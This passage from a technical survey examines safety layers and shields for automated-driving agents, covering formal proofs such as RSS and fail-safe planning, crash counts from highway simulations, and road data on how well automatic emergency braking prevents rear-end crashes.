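Between 56 and 86 m, the layer allows only braking. Below 56 m, the theorem no longer applies, because the vehicle ahead could force a crash.

When the other car is behind, the controller's fallback is to accelerate. That works with two cars, but a third car in front could require braking at the same moment. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that the front car never has to speed up for a car approaching from behind, and the front car's duties towards different cars therefore cannot conflict.

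In the first section's runs behind a hard-braking car, the layer also raised the agent's average reward from 5.4 to 16.5, so the added safety did not reduce reward in this test. The researchers had to thin out the simulated traffic to find enough starting states that satisfied the invariant.

Prebet and colleagues also tried to prove that the agent's neural network was safe without a safety layer. Their verification tool searched the whole range of inputs covered by the theorem and found 14,917 regions in which the network output an unsafe action. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

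They then trained a second agent in traffic where cars often braked hard, and it completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The same search still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from these produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The test runs had missed all of these cases, which is a strong reason to keep the safety layer even when an agent tests well.

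### When the simulator departs from the specification

The theorem applies to the written specification of a highway case study, and highway-env differs from it in several ways. Replacing the "slower" action, as described in the first section, removed only one of these differences. Under the specification, the car may get less than full braking power, but the simulator always delivers full power, so an agent can learn to rely on braking power it may not have. The simulated drivers also rarely brake hard, so the agent has little chance to learn how to respond when they do.

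Because of these differences, one of the two versions of the layer would have been switched off in most highway-env states, since it normally checks actions only while traffic behaves as the model predicts. Prebet and colleagues replaced that condition with a simpler test of whether the car is inside the invariant. They also had to adjust the speed limits in the test because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. If someone installs a proven layer in a new simulator without comparing it with the model, the layer may be switched off without their knowing.

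The simulator also produced crashes that the theorem rules out. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the second agent's car crashed even when it made an emergency stop. These crashes happened because highway-env moves each car in time steps, and the error from a coarse step can push two cars into contact. With finer steps, they disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the neural network remained.

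Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They add that in other projects the error may be in the model rather than the simulator. Here the written specification settled which one was wrong, but many projects have no such document.

### Fail-safe planning at TU Munich

The proofs so far use a formula fixed in advance. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have the car prove each plan safe while it drives, which lets the method deal with whatever road and traffic it meets. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure, which repeats in every planning cycle:

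1. A planner proposes an intended motion, based on what other drivers will most likely do.
2. The method predicts every position that each other road user could legally reach, for each moment ahead.
3. It finds the last point on the intended motion from which the car can certainly still avoid all those positions.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, which ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
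5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise it keeps to the last verified plan and carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre at the end of it.

Step 5 covers the case where the action set is empty. The car always has a verified manoeuvre in reserve from the previous cycle, so it can act safely even if every new proposal fails the check. As in the earlier proofs, the argument is by induction and requires a verified plan at the start.

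The prediction in step 2 is called set-based because it yields a set of positions instead of a single expected path. The sets grow fast. If a car at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions along the lane cover 5.5 m after 1 s, 22 m after 2 s and almost 50 m after 3 s. Pek and Althoff require only the short first part of the intended motion and the fail-safe manoeuvre to avoid these sets. A layer that required this of the whole intended motion would reject most plans in traffic.

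Step 4 uses invariably safe sets, which contain only states from which the car can avoid collisions forever if others drive legally. They therefore lie inside the recoverable set. Calculating such a set exactly is too slow for a moving car, so the method uses a smaller set that it can calculate in time.

Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series and on recordings of dense urban traffic. They report that it could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. They also criticise RSS because it assumes that other drivers follow common-sense rules, and real drivers may not. Their own guarantee has a similar condition, since step 2 covers only legal behaviour. They acknowledge this, writing that after a collision one could prove that another road user had broken the rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020),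 another paper on the method, calls the property "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident whatever others do within the traffic rules.

### Learning agents with a fail-safe manoeuvre

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff added this kind of check to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). They used 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German highways, in scenes of about 12 seconds. In each scene, they removed one vehicle and had the agent drive from that vehicle's starting position to its final one. The agent could change lanes or carry on, and the layer removed every choice that might lead to a collision, given the predicted positions of other vehicles. If no choice was left, a cruise controller with its own safety proof took over.

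*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, later extended the approach to three junctions in the German city of Aachen. An invariably safe braking set contains the positions and speeds at which the car keeps a safe distance behind every position the vehicle ahead might occupy, while staying within the speed limit. These sets are quicker to calculate than those of Pek and Althoff. The layer attaches one of two fail-safe manoeuvres to each permitted action, either braking fully to a stop or accelerating until the car has cleared the junction and then stopping.

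| Test | Collisions caused, without layer | Collisions caused, with layer | Goal reached, without layer | Goal reached, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Highway, network without memory | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Aachen, Bendplatz | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Aachen, Frankenburg | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| Aachen, Heckstraße | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |

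The zeros refer only to collisions that the agent's car caused. In both studies, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react to the agent, so some hit it from behind. The researchers excluded those collisions, which is reasonable for testing a guarantee about causing accidents, but the figures don't show how many crashes would remain in traffic that reacts.

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff excluded more from their urban study. They dropped scenes that began outside the invariably safe set and scenes in which another vehicle appeared close to the car during the first planning cycle. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists, gave the layer exact positions, and included no hidden vehicles. Several of these exclusions remove the situations where a layer is most likely to have no safe action, so the results confirm the proof under its assumptions but give little evidence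 of how often those assumptions hold.

Both parts of the urban layer were necessary. With only the check on lanes, the agents still caused collisions in 1.9 to 4.6 per cent of test scenes, and with only the check on junctions, they did so in 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. With the full layer, the cars reached the goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this mainly to the cars waiting at junctions. The layer had no right-of-way rules, so a car stayed put until the junction was certain to be free.

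The highway agents also came to depend on the layer. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff switched it off, the agents trained with it collided in 23 and 27 per cent of test scenes, compared with about 1 per cent for agents trained without it. The protected agents had never experienced a dangerous situation in training, so they had not learned to get out of one. Agents that trained without the layer and drove with it caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 per cent of scenes. If training takes place in a simulator, where crashes harm no one, adding the layer only after training looks better, because the agent then has some skill of its own if the layer fails.

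Krasowski's dissertation extends the work to traffic rules for ships. Its safety layer includes an emergency controller meant to minimize the risk of collision when the other vessel breaks the rules.

### Which broken assumptions bring the crash back

Each proof fails when reality goes outside its assumptions, though the details differ:

| Proof | Driving outside the model | Lower friction | Late detection |
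|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | The leader brakes harder than assumed, or another car cuts in too close | The car brakes more weakly than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | The response takes longer than $\rho$ |
| Single-lane proof | Another car enters the lane, or the leader brakes beyond its limit | The car brakes more weakly than its guaranteed minimum | The controller acts on a hazard more than $T$ seconds late |
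| Fail-safe planning | Another road user makes an illegal move that the prediction left out | The car cannot follow the planned fail-safe manoeuvre | A vehicle is missing from the prediction |

Even a moderate error in the assumed braking limit can cause a crash. In the RSS example with a gap of exactly 111 m, if the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops about 11 m earlier, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 9.5 m/s. A leader that runs into a stationary lorry stops in a far shorter distance still. This can happen without the leader driving illegally, and it breaks the same assumption.

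In fail-safe planning, the car verifies its backup manoeuvre only against the predicted positions of other traffic, so an illegal move by another driver can invalidate it. Pek and Althoff say that their prediction adjusts to individual drivers who break the rules. This helps once a driver has begun to do so, but by then the car may already be too close to avoid a crash.

A slippery road increases the safe distance even though it weakens both cars' braking. In the RSS example, halving the braking of both cars raises the safe distance from 111 to 191 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different braking values for rain, ice and snow, so the car has to recognise the surface before it needs to brake. The Aachen study assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², which gives a fail-safe stop of 12 m from 50 km/h. At 5 m/s², the stop takes 19 m and may end inside the junction.

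The safe distance in the highway study of 2020 depends heavily on such values. The study assumed a reaction time of 0.32 s and braking at 11.5 m/s² for both cars, which gives a safe distance of less than 10 m at 30 m/s. If the rear car could brake at only 8 m/s² while the leader reached 11.5 m/s², the safe distance would be about 27 m. The agents with the layer never went below the study's safe distance, but that result holds for very good brakes on a dry road.

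Late detection has the same effect as a longer response time. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 83 m because its designers assumed a response time of 0.5 s. If the response takes 1 s, the gap is 28 m too short, and in the worst case the car hits the vehicle ahead at 15 m/s. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. A sensor that takes half a second to recognise a vehicle violates this assumption, even if the rest of the system works perfectly.

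Computing time adds to the delay. Krasowski notes that the methods in her dissertation assume instant calculation, and that researchers have tested most methods of this kind mainly in simulation. She proposes using checks that return a usable answer whenever they are stopped, and running trials on a full-size research car. A layer's designers cannot know which response time to put into the formula until they have measured the full delay from sensor to brake on the real vehicle.

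## Simulation experiments: the crashes that remain

Researchers can test a safety layer in simulation by running it with an agent and artificial traffic. Unlike a proof, which applies only if its assumptions hold, a simulation can include situations the designers did not foresee. Researchers can count the crashes that still occur and replay them to look for the cause.

Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes the method. A model written in a formal specification language defines which actions are safe and restricts a trained agent to them as it drives on a simulated highway. The software repeats the simulation many times to estimate how likely a given outcome is. Vu reports that a shield based on RSS, the safe-distance model of the previous section, improved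 the agent's safety, but his summary gives no crash rates. Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk later set a highway problem as the shared case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, and two other groups tested safety layers on it.

### Crash counts with and without the layer

Bombarda and colleagues took their agents from this case study, two for a single-lane road and two for a three-lane road. For each road, training penalized the ordinary agent for collisions and rewarded it for driving fast and keeping right. The other agent received rewards for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes, so it learned to crash.

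The layer's if-then rules from the first section, for slowing down, speeding up and keeping right, appear in the table below as "safe", "fast" and "keep right". The "safe" rule uses the RSS safe distance, and the "fast" rule applies when the gap exceeds that distance by a set margin, for example 70 per cent. "Super safe", a stricter alternative to "safe", slows the car at a fixed and much larger distance.

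If no rule applies, the layer leaves the agent's action unchanged. Before the driving tests, Bombarda and colleagues checked the rules with a model checker, a program that examines all the states a model can reach. They confirmed, for example, that the layer always selects "slower" when the gap is too small. This shows that the layer selects the intended action, but not that the action prevents a crash.

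Each combination of road, agent and rule set ran 50 times at one decision per second and 50 times at two. A run ended after 100 simulated seconds or at the first crash.

| Road and agent | Rules | Crashes in 100 runs | Average km per run, 1 decision/s | Average km per run, 2 decisions/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, ordinary | None | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | Super safe | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| | Safe | 0 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
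| | Safe and fast | 0 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| One lane, trained to crash | None | 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| | Super safe | 0 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| | Safe | 0 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| | Safe and fast | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Three lanes, ordinary | None | 10 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| | Safe, fast and keep right | 0 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| Three lanes, trained to crash | None | 100 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| | Safe, fast and keep right | 1 | 1.97 | 2.04 |

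The agents crashed 210 times in 400 runs without the layer and once in 800 runs with it. But 200 of the 210 crashes came from the agents trained to crash. For the ordinary agents, only the three-lane road provides evidence that the layer reduces crashes. There it cut the count from 10 in 100 runs to none. On the single lane, the ordinary agent never crashed, so no rule set could reduce its crashes.

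An agent trained to crash is still a useful test because it steers the car into dangerous situations that an ordinary agent would rarely reach. With the safety layer, it finished 399 of 400 runs without a crash. This shows that simple rules can restrain a very bad driver in this traffic, but not how much they would improve a good driver's safety.

The 800 runs with the layer total about 1,075 km, which many motorists drive in a month. Even if there had been no crashes over that distance, the true crash rate could still be far too high for a real car.

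### Fewer crashes and less distance

A car that stands still will not run into the vehicle ahead, so a crash count is not enough without a measure of progress. Under the super-safe rule, the ordinary agent covered only 0.06 to 0.08 km per run, averaging less than 1 m/s.

This rule always assumes that the car is at its top speed and that the vehicle ahead is stationary. With a top speed of 30 m/s and the values of the 111 m example, the car must slow down whenever the gap is 168 m or less, however slowly it is moving. With the same values, the ordinary RSS distance for two cars at 10 m/s would be about 26 m.

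The super-safe rule therefore slows the car until the vehicle ahead has driven out of view, and then the layer stops intervening. The ordinary agent then slows to a stop on its own, which is why it also covered less than 1 km without any layer. The agent trained to crash always tries to speed up, so it covered more than 1.3 km under the same rule. Testing the rule with only one of these agents would have been misleading.

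The runs in which the car stopped count as crash-free, but on a real motorway, a car that stops in a live lane endangers everyone behind it.

More safety did not always reduce the distance driven. With the rule for speeding up, the ordinary single-lane agent drove almost 50 per cent farther than it did alone, and still had no crashes. It had been driving far below the speed the gap allowed, so the rule could make it much faster.

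Even then, its average speed was only about 14 m/s. On three lanes, the average was about 20 m/s. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 13 m from 14 m/s, 25 m from 20 m/s, and 56 m from 30 m/s. These runs therefore give limited evidence about fast traffic, where longer braking distances leave a car with no safe action much sooner.

As a side effect of the keep-right rule, the ordinary three-lane agent drove less in the right-hand lane at one decision per second, covering 1.34 km there per run with the layer and 1.79 km without it. The agent had learned to prefer that lane, whereas the rule moves the car there only when the lane is completely free. Bombarda and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the layer's priority on safety.

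The trade-off also appears when a car merges from a slip road. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested an agent with a safety layer in the highway-env simulator. The car started on a one-lane ramp, 80 m before a merging zone only 70 m long, and the agent made two decisions per second. The researchers ran 400 tests at each of three traffic densities and compared the agent with a conventional planner, which generates many possible paths and picks the best.

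In dense traffic, the planner merged in 10.4 s on average and collided in 1.2 per cent of runs, while the agent with the layer took 11.9 s and collided in 0.3 per cent. In light traffic, the planner was again about a second faster but collided in 2.7 per cent of runs, compared with 0.5 per cent for the agent. The agent's lower collision rates seem worth the short delay, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer because the two systems choose their actions in different ways.

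To isolate the safety layer's effect, Li and colleagues also trained an agent without it. This agent had the same collision rates as the full system, 0.3 per cent in dense traffic and 0.5 per cent in medium and light traffic. It had also trained under a limit on risky behaviour, which may have left the layer few collisions to prevent.

The layer did improve other results in dense traffic, raising the share of successful merges from 97.2 to 99.0 per cent and lowering the average safety cost from 0.23 to 0.02. That cost covers actual collisions, predicted collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres, such as a right turn after the car has merged. A layer can therefore make driving look much safer on a combined measure without changing the number of crashes.

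### A crash outside the layer's view

The one crash in the 800 runs happened on the three-lane road, when the agent trained to crash was making one decision per second. The car received data on only the four closest vehicles ahead, and all four were in other lanes.

The layer's rule for this case made things worse. Bombarda and colleagues specified that the layer should stay inactive when it observes no vehicle ahead in the car's own lane. They wrote that the vehicle might be out of range, or the four closest vehicles might all be in other lanes, and considered intervention unnecessary in both cases. That is reasonable if the road ahead is empty for 200 m, but not if the data omit a much closer vehicle.

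The agent could therefore choose its own speed until the missing vehicle came into view. By then it was too late to avoid a crash, because the agent made only one decision per second. A list containing the nearest vehicle in each lane would have included that vehicle all along.

The researchers found the cause by inspecting the run by hand. They then ran 50 more tests at two decisions per second, and none ended in a crash, just as in the original 50 at that rate. But if the crash rate had stayed at one in 50, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of no crashes in 100 runs. The faster rate probably helped, since it halves the response time, but the test is too small to show that it solved the problem.

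Faster decisions did not help the ordinary three-lane agent when it drove without a layer. It crashed four times in 50 runs at one decision per second and six times at two decisions per second. A shorter response time helps only if the agent or the layer uses it to choose a better action.

The override probably did not cause the crash in the 800 runs. Without the layer, the same agent crashed in every run, after 0.35 km on average. Switching the layer off would almost certainly have led to a different, earlier crash.

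Limited observation range can cause a similar problem. Bombarda and colleagues note that the required safe distance can exceed the distance over which the car observes other vehicles, even with an extremely short response time. A fast car may then already be too close to a stationary vehicle when it first detects that vehicle. They recorded no crash of this kind in their tests.

### Crashes from an inaccurate world model

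The highway experiment in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* used a stricter kind of shield. It computed the allowed actions in advance from a model of the road and permitted no risk of the car ever coming within 20 m of another vehicle. The task had four versions, with two or three lanes and a fixed or changeable speed for the agent's car.

The training crashes mentioned in the first section occurred in the three-lane version with changeable speed. The paper's discussion gives no count of them. Since the shield allowed no risk, any crash must have happened either because the model was wrong or because the car started from a state with no safe action.

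This version was also by far the hardest to model. Its shield has 232,216 entries, compared with 3,553 for two lanes and changeable speed. The model must also include the previous action, because the speed after an "idle" or lane-change command depends on it. The target-speed problem in the first section has the same cause, which is that a command in highway-env can continue to affect speed after the agent has chosen another one.

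The 20 m buffer should absorb small errors, so a crash requires an error that is large or lasts long enough for the car to lose the whole buffer. Once the car enters the buffer, it has broken the safety rule, and the shield by definition permits no action, although braking could still prevent contact or reduce the impact. A design for a real car would need additional actions for this stage.

In the three-lane task with fixed speed, blocked lanes can leave the agent with no safe action. It cannot brake, so it can only change lanes or carry on. If it is beside a vehicle in the right-hand lane and has another close in front, it cannot avoid a collision. The shield avoids this situation by acting earlier. According to the shield's explanation, an agent in the middle lane that is closing on a vehicle in the right-hand lane should move left while it can still overtake the vehicle in its own lane.

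This is an example of how the recoverable set applies to traffic. However, the analysis covers the model's states and does not measure how often simulated cars reached a state with no safe action.

### When the replacement action is unsafe

Li and colleagues' averages correspond to 1.2 collisions per 400 runs in dense traffic and two per 400 at each of the other densities. They do not analyse individual collisions or give their causes, but the design of the layer suggests several possible ones.

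Before the agent changes lanes, the layer predicts where the car and its neighbours will be. It assumes that each neighbour keeps its current speed, so its prediction would be wrong if a driver accelerated to close a gap. If the layer predicts a collision, it replaces the lane change with the action "slower".

The safety layer also selects "slower" when the car is alongside a vehicle in the target lane and the agent chooses to keep speed or accelerate. Slowing down often opens a gap behind that vehicle. But the layer does not check whether "slower" is safe, so it would select it even if the ramp were about to end or another vehicle were closing in from behind.

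According to the accompanying theorem, the expected safety cost falls when the layer replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The proof assumes that the same will happen at every later step, so the theorem does not apply to states where every action is unsafe.

Another comparison used a version of the system that learned from one step at a time instead of several. After the layer was added, the collision rate rose from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent in dense traffic and fell from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent in light traffic. That is about three more collisions in 400 runs in dense traffic and one fewer in light traffic. Differences this small could be chance, so they are not evidence that the layer caused crashes.

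Li and colleagues suggest better tuning, training that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, and collision limits in the low-level controller that steers and brakes. The collision limits would add a check after the safety layer has chosen its action, but they would need more computing time, and there could still be no steering or braking command that avoids a collision.

### Working down a ranked list

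*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield, also built for the ABZ case study, that checks the agent's actions in ranked order and allows the first one that passes.

The shield allows an action if it finds no way for the time-to-collision with any other vehicle to fall below 2 s before the next check. Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues chose 2 s because it is the boundary for emergency action in a Japanese safety standard and in United Nations guidelines on collision warnings.

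They tested several agents on one-lane and three-lane roads and report that the shield effectively prevented collisions, with only a minor loss of driving efficiency. Their summary gives no crash counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It also does not specify what the shield does if no action on the list passes.

That case could arise in ordinary traffic, for example when another car cuts in 15 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower. The time-to-collision is already 1.5 s, and no action can raise it to 2 s at once. If the 2 s requirement applies from the first moment, every action fails it, including full braking, which might be the right choice. The shield therefore needs a fallback even though the car may still be able to avoid a crash.

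The 2 s limit can also take effect too late. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle reaches the limit at a gap of 60 m. The car in the first section's example needs 86 m to stop from that speed, so by then it is already in an unrecoverable state, unless it can change lanes.

A check of current speeds alone would allow one car to follow another at the same speed, even at a gap of 5 m, because the gap is not closing and there is no finite time-to-collision. How well the shield guards against such close following depends on how hard the leader can brake in its model before the next check.

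Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues limit the search to the next check so that it always finishes quickly. They argue that this is enough because the shield will check again. The grid example in the theory section showed that it is enough only if the rule itself leaves room to stop.

### Could the crash have been avoided?

A crash count does not separate unavoidable crashes from those a better system would have avoided. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) propose a test to distinguish them. They simulate the same situation with a careful human driver in place of the automated system. If the careful driver would also crash, they classify the collision as unavoidable.

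The driver model comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association and represents a skilled driver. When another car cuts in, the driver notices the hazard once that car has moved 0.375 m sideways, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and needs another 0.75 s to apply the brakes.

Earlier researchers called a crash avoidable if different settings in the car's own path planner would have prevented it. Tran, Riviere and colleagues object that a fault in perception or control may have caused the crash, and no planner setting can repair such a fault. Their test also allows a fair comparison between different systems, because it does not depend on any one planner's design.

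They apply it to oncoming vehicles that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle. In the U-turn case, an oncoming car turns across the automated car's path with its steering wheel at full lock. Its turning radius is

$$r = \frac{w}{\sin \alpha},$$

where $w$ is the distance between its front and rear axles and $\alpha$ is the average steering angle of the front wheels. With $w = 2.8$ m and $\alpha = 35°$, the radius is 4.9 m. At 5 m/s, the oncoming car is crosswise on the road after about 1.5 s. With the delays used for cut-ins, judgement and brake operation alone take 1.15 s, so a careful driver would have less than 0.4 s of braking by then. Whether a crash follows depends mainly on the distance between the cars when the turn begins.

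The tests covered six learned driving agents and Autoware, an open-source driving system that some commercial taxis and buses use. All of them showed weaknesses in situations where the careful driver would have avoided a collision. Better perception, planning or control could have prevented those crashes. Autoware became substantially safer with a shield that checked its control commands.

A situation that the benchmark classifies as "unavoidable" may still be recoverable, because the careful driver brakes but never swerves, and reacts more slowly than many machines. In the 80 m example of the first section, a driver who needed 1.15 s before braking at 8 m/s² would take about 91 m to stop and would crash, although a machine that reacted faster could stop in time.

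Developers should therefore not excuse a crash just because a careful driver would also have had it. To find out whether the car could still have avoided the crash, they would have to search every sequence of actions it could carry out from its exact state, including steering. They could then repeat the search from progressively earlier states to find the last moment at which the crash was avoidable. This would show whether other traffic forced the car into a state with no safe action or the layer let the car enter one.

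### What simulated traffic can and cannot show

Simulators make such searches possible because researchers can repeat the same traffic exactly and change one thing at a time. They can switch off the layer, shorten the response time, or add the missing vehicle to the sensor data. They can also create thousands of emergencies without hurting anyone. This is a much better way to find design errors than waiting for rare events on the road.

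Estimating how often a real car would crash is harder because the rate depends on how often other vehicles brake hard, cut in or block a lane, and a simulator's designers decide this. Prebet and colleagues found that drivers in highway-env rarely brake hard, so a low crash rate there may reflect mild traffic more than a good safety layer. Using an agent trained to crash inflates the rate instead.

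A simulation can also miss crashes because its physics is simplified. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their vehicle model ignores forces, friction and inertia, which makes it unsuitable for precise control in highly dynamic road conditions. The simulated car always brakes as commanded, so the experiments cannot test how the safety layer would perform on ice.

Computing time is another difference between the simulation and a real road. In the tests by Bombarda and colleagues, the layer averaged at most 6.07 s of computing time per run of 200 decisions, or about 0.03 s per decision. A car at 30 m/s covers almost 1 m in that time. In highway-env, the traffic waits until the next action arrives, so even a layer ten times slower would cause no additional crashes there.

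Simulated drivers also react unusually fast. Li and colleagues control the surrounding vehicles with the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. The standard model includes no reaction time. In the tests by Bombarda and colleagues, the other vehicles could update their actions 15 times per second, while the agent's car chose an action only once or twice per second.

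This matters most for induced crashes. In the first section's example, a car braked hard for a shadow, and a driver 20 m behind reacted 1 s later and ran into it. If that driver had reacted within one fifteenth of a second and braked just as hard, the gap would have shrunk by only 2 m and there would have been no crash. The tests by Bombarda and colleagues could hardly have produced a rear-end crash with following drivers who react this quickly, even though the layer had no data on vehicles behind.

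## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

On public roads, cars sometimes have to brake on ice, and the drivers behind them need time to react. Most of the road data on overrides comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cameras or radar detect that the car is about to hit something, and the system brakes if the driver hasn't. AEB is a simple safety layer in which the agent is a human and the only replacement action is braking.

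Nearly every new light vehicle in the United States now has automatic emergency braking. CollisionWeek's *Automakers Complete Automatic Braking Pledge as NHTSA Proposes Delaying Federal Mandate* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers that signed a 2016 voluntary commitment have met its final target. The commitment required little braking. According to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*, a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph would pass even if it then hit the test obstacle with 36 per cent of its original kinetic energy. Current systems generally perform much better.

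### How many rear-end crashes AEB prevents

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. It compared cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) to measure how much less often the equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead.

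| Severity of the rear-end crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All severities | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

Every car with AEB in the study also had a forward collision warning, so the figures measure the combined effect of the warning and the automatic braking. Some of the benefit comes from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves.

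Police reports don't record how far each car had travelled. PARTS therefore used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a stand-in for time spent in traffic. If $S$ counts the crashes in which a group of cars hit the vehicle ahead and $C$ counts those in which another vehicle hit them from behind, the effectiveness is

$$1 - \frac{S_{\text{with}}/C_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{without}}/C_{\text{without}}}.$$

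Suppose cars without AEB hit other vehicles 1,000 times and are hit 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit other vehicles 500 times and are hit 1,000 times. The formula gives 50 per cent. In practice, PARTS used a regression that also accounts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

The method assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car is hit from behind, but hard braking can cause such crashes. If it did, the comparison would count the added crashes as extra driving and overstate AEB's benefit. For example, if AEB raised the number of these crashes by 5 per cent, $C_{\text{with}}$ would be too high, and the true reduction would be about 46.6 per cent instead of 49.1. PARTS defends this control group by citing a separate study that used actual mileage and supported the choice. A large effect would probably have shown up in that study, though a small one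 might not.

Recent cars are also hard to evaluate because almost all of them have AEB, leaving few without it for comparison. Newer cars crash less for other reasons too. For models from 2020 on, PARTS extended the trend among unequipped cars of 2015 to 2019 to estimate the improvement expected without AEB, then subtracted it. If that trend sped up or levelled off after 2019, the estimates for recent cars are somewhat wrong.

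AEB reduced serious and fatal crashes less than crashes overall. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances the systems were not built for. The injury figures also combine crashes that AEB prevented with crashes it made milder, because the data can't separate the two. If braking turns a serious injury into a bruise, the crash is no longer counted in the bottom row of the table but is still counted in the top row.

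Automatic braking for pedestrians has had a much smaller effect so far. PARTS estimates that it reduced frontal crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent (confidence interval 3.6 to 13.2 per cent).

### Speed, light and weather

AEB's effectiveness in preventing rear-end crashes varied with the posted speed limit, but the limit is a poor measure of how fast a car was going, and police reports rarely give its actual speed. Tests on closed tracks help fill this gap. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, reports that in NHTSA's preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

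On public roads, too, PARTS found that AEB was less effective in the dark and at dawn or dusk than in daylight. This was true for all rear-end crashes and for those with injuries. AEB was also less effective at preventing injury crashes in bad weather, on curves and on roads that were not dry. These conditions often occur together, but PARTS analysed them one at a time, so the data don't show how much of AEB's reduced effectiveness on wet winter evenings is due to darkness.

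PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined the effect of road surface using 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the one ahead. For each surface, it compared the share of these striking cars that had AEB with the share among cars hit from behind. If AEB worked equally well on every surface, the two shares should vary in the same way. They did on dry and wet roads. On ice, snow and mud, cars with AEB were overrepresented among the striking cars, which suggests that AEB was less effective there.

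The earlier result for roads that were "not dry" may therefore be due more to ice and snow than to rain, although it covered only injury crashes. PARTS suggests reduced grip and poorer sensor performance in such conditions as possible reasons. These are different causes of residual crashes, and researchers can't distinguish them using police reports. About 98 per cent of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads, so even a total failure of AEB on ice would hardly change the overall figure.

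AEB's benefit also varied with the driver's age. In an earlier PARTS analysis, it prevented 52.3 per cent of rear-end crashes for drivers under 25 and 35.3 per cent for those aged 75 and over. This difference may arise because older drivers respond more slowly to the warning, but the data don't show whether that is the reason.

### What the remaining half does not reveal

If AEB prevents 49 of every 100 rear-end crashes, some of the other 51 may still have been avoidable. PARTS knew whether a car was built with AEB but not whether the system was switched on, so it may have been off in some crashes. The camera may have missed the vehicle ahead, or the software may have braked late or gently because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms. On ice, the system may have braked when it would have on a dry road, which was too late.

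Two fleets could both show an AEB effectiveness of 49 per cent for different reasons. In one fleet, AEB might prevent every crash when it is on, but drivers have switched it off in 51 per cent of the dangerous situations. In the other, it might always be on, but in 51 per cent of those situations nothing could have prevented the crash. The first fleet needs a system that drivers are willing to leave on. Better software would help the second only if it acted earlier.

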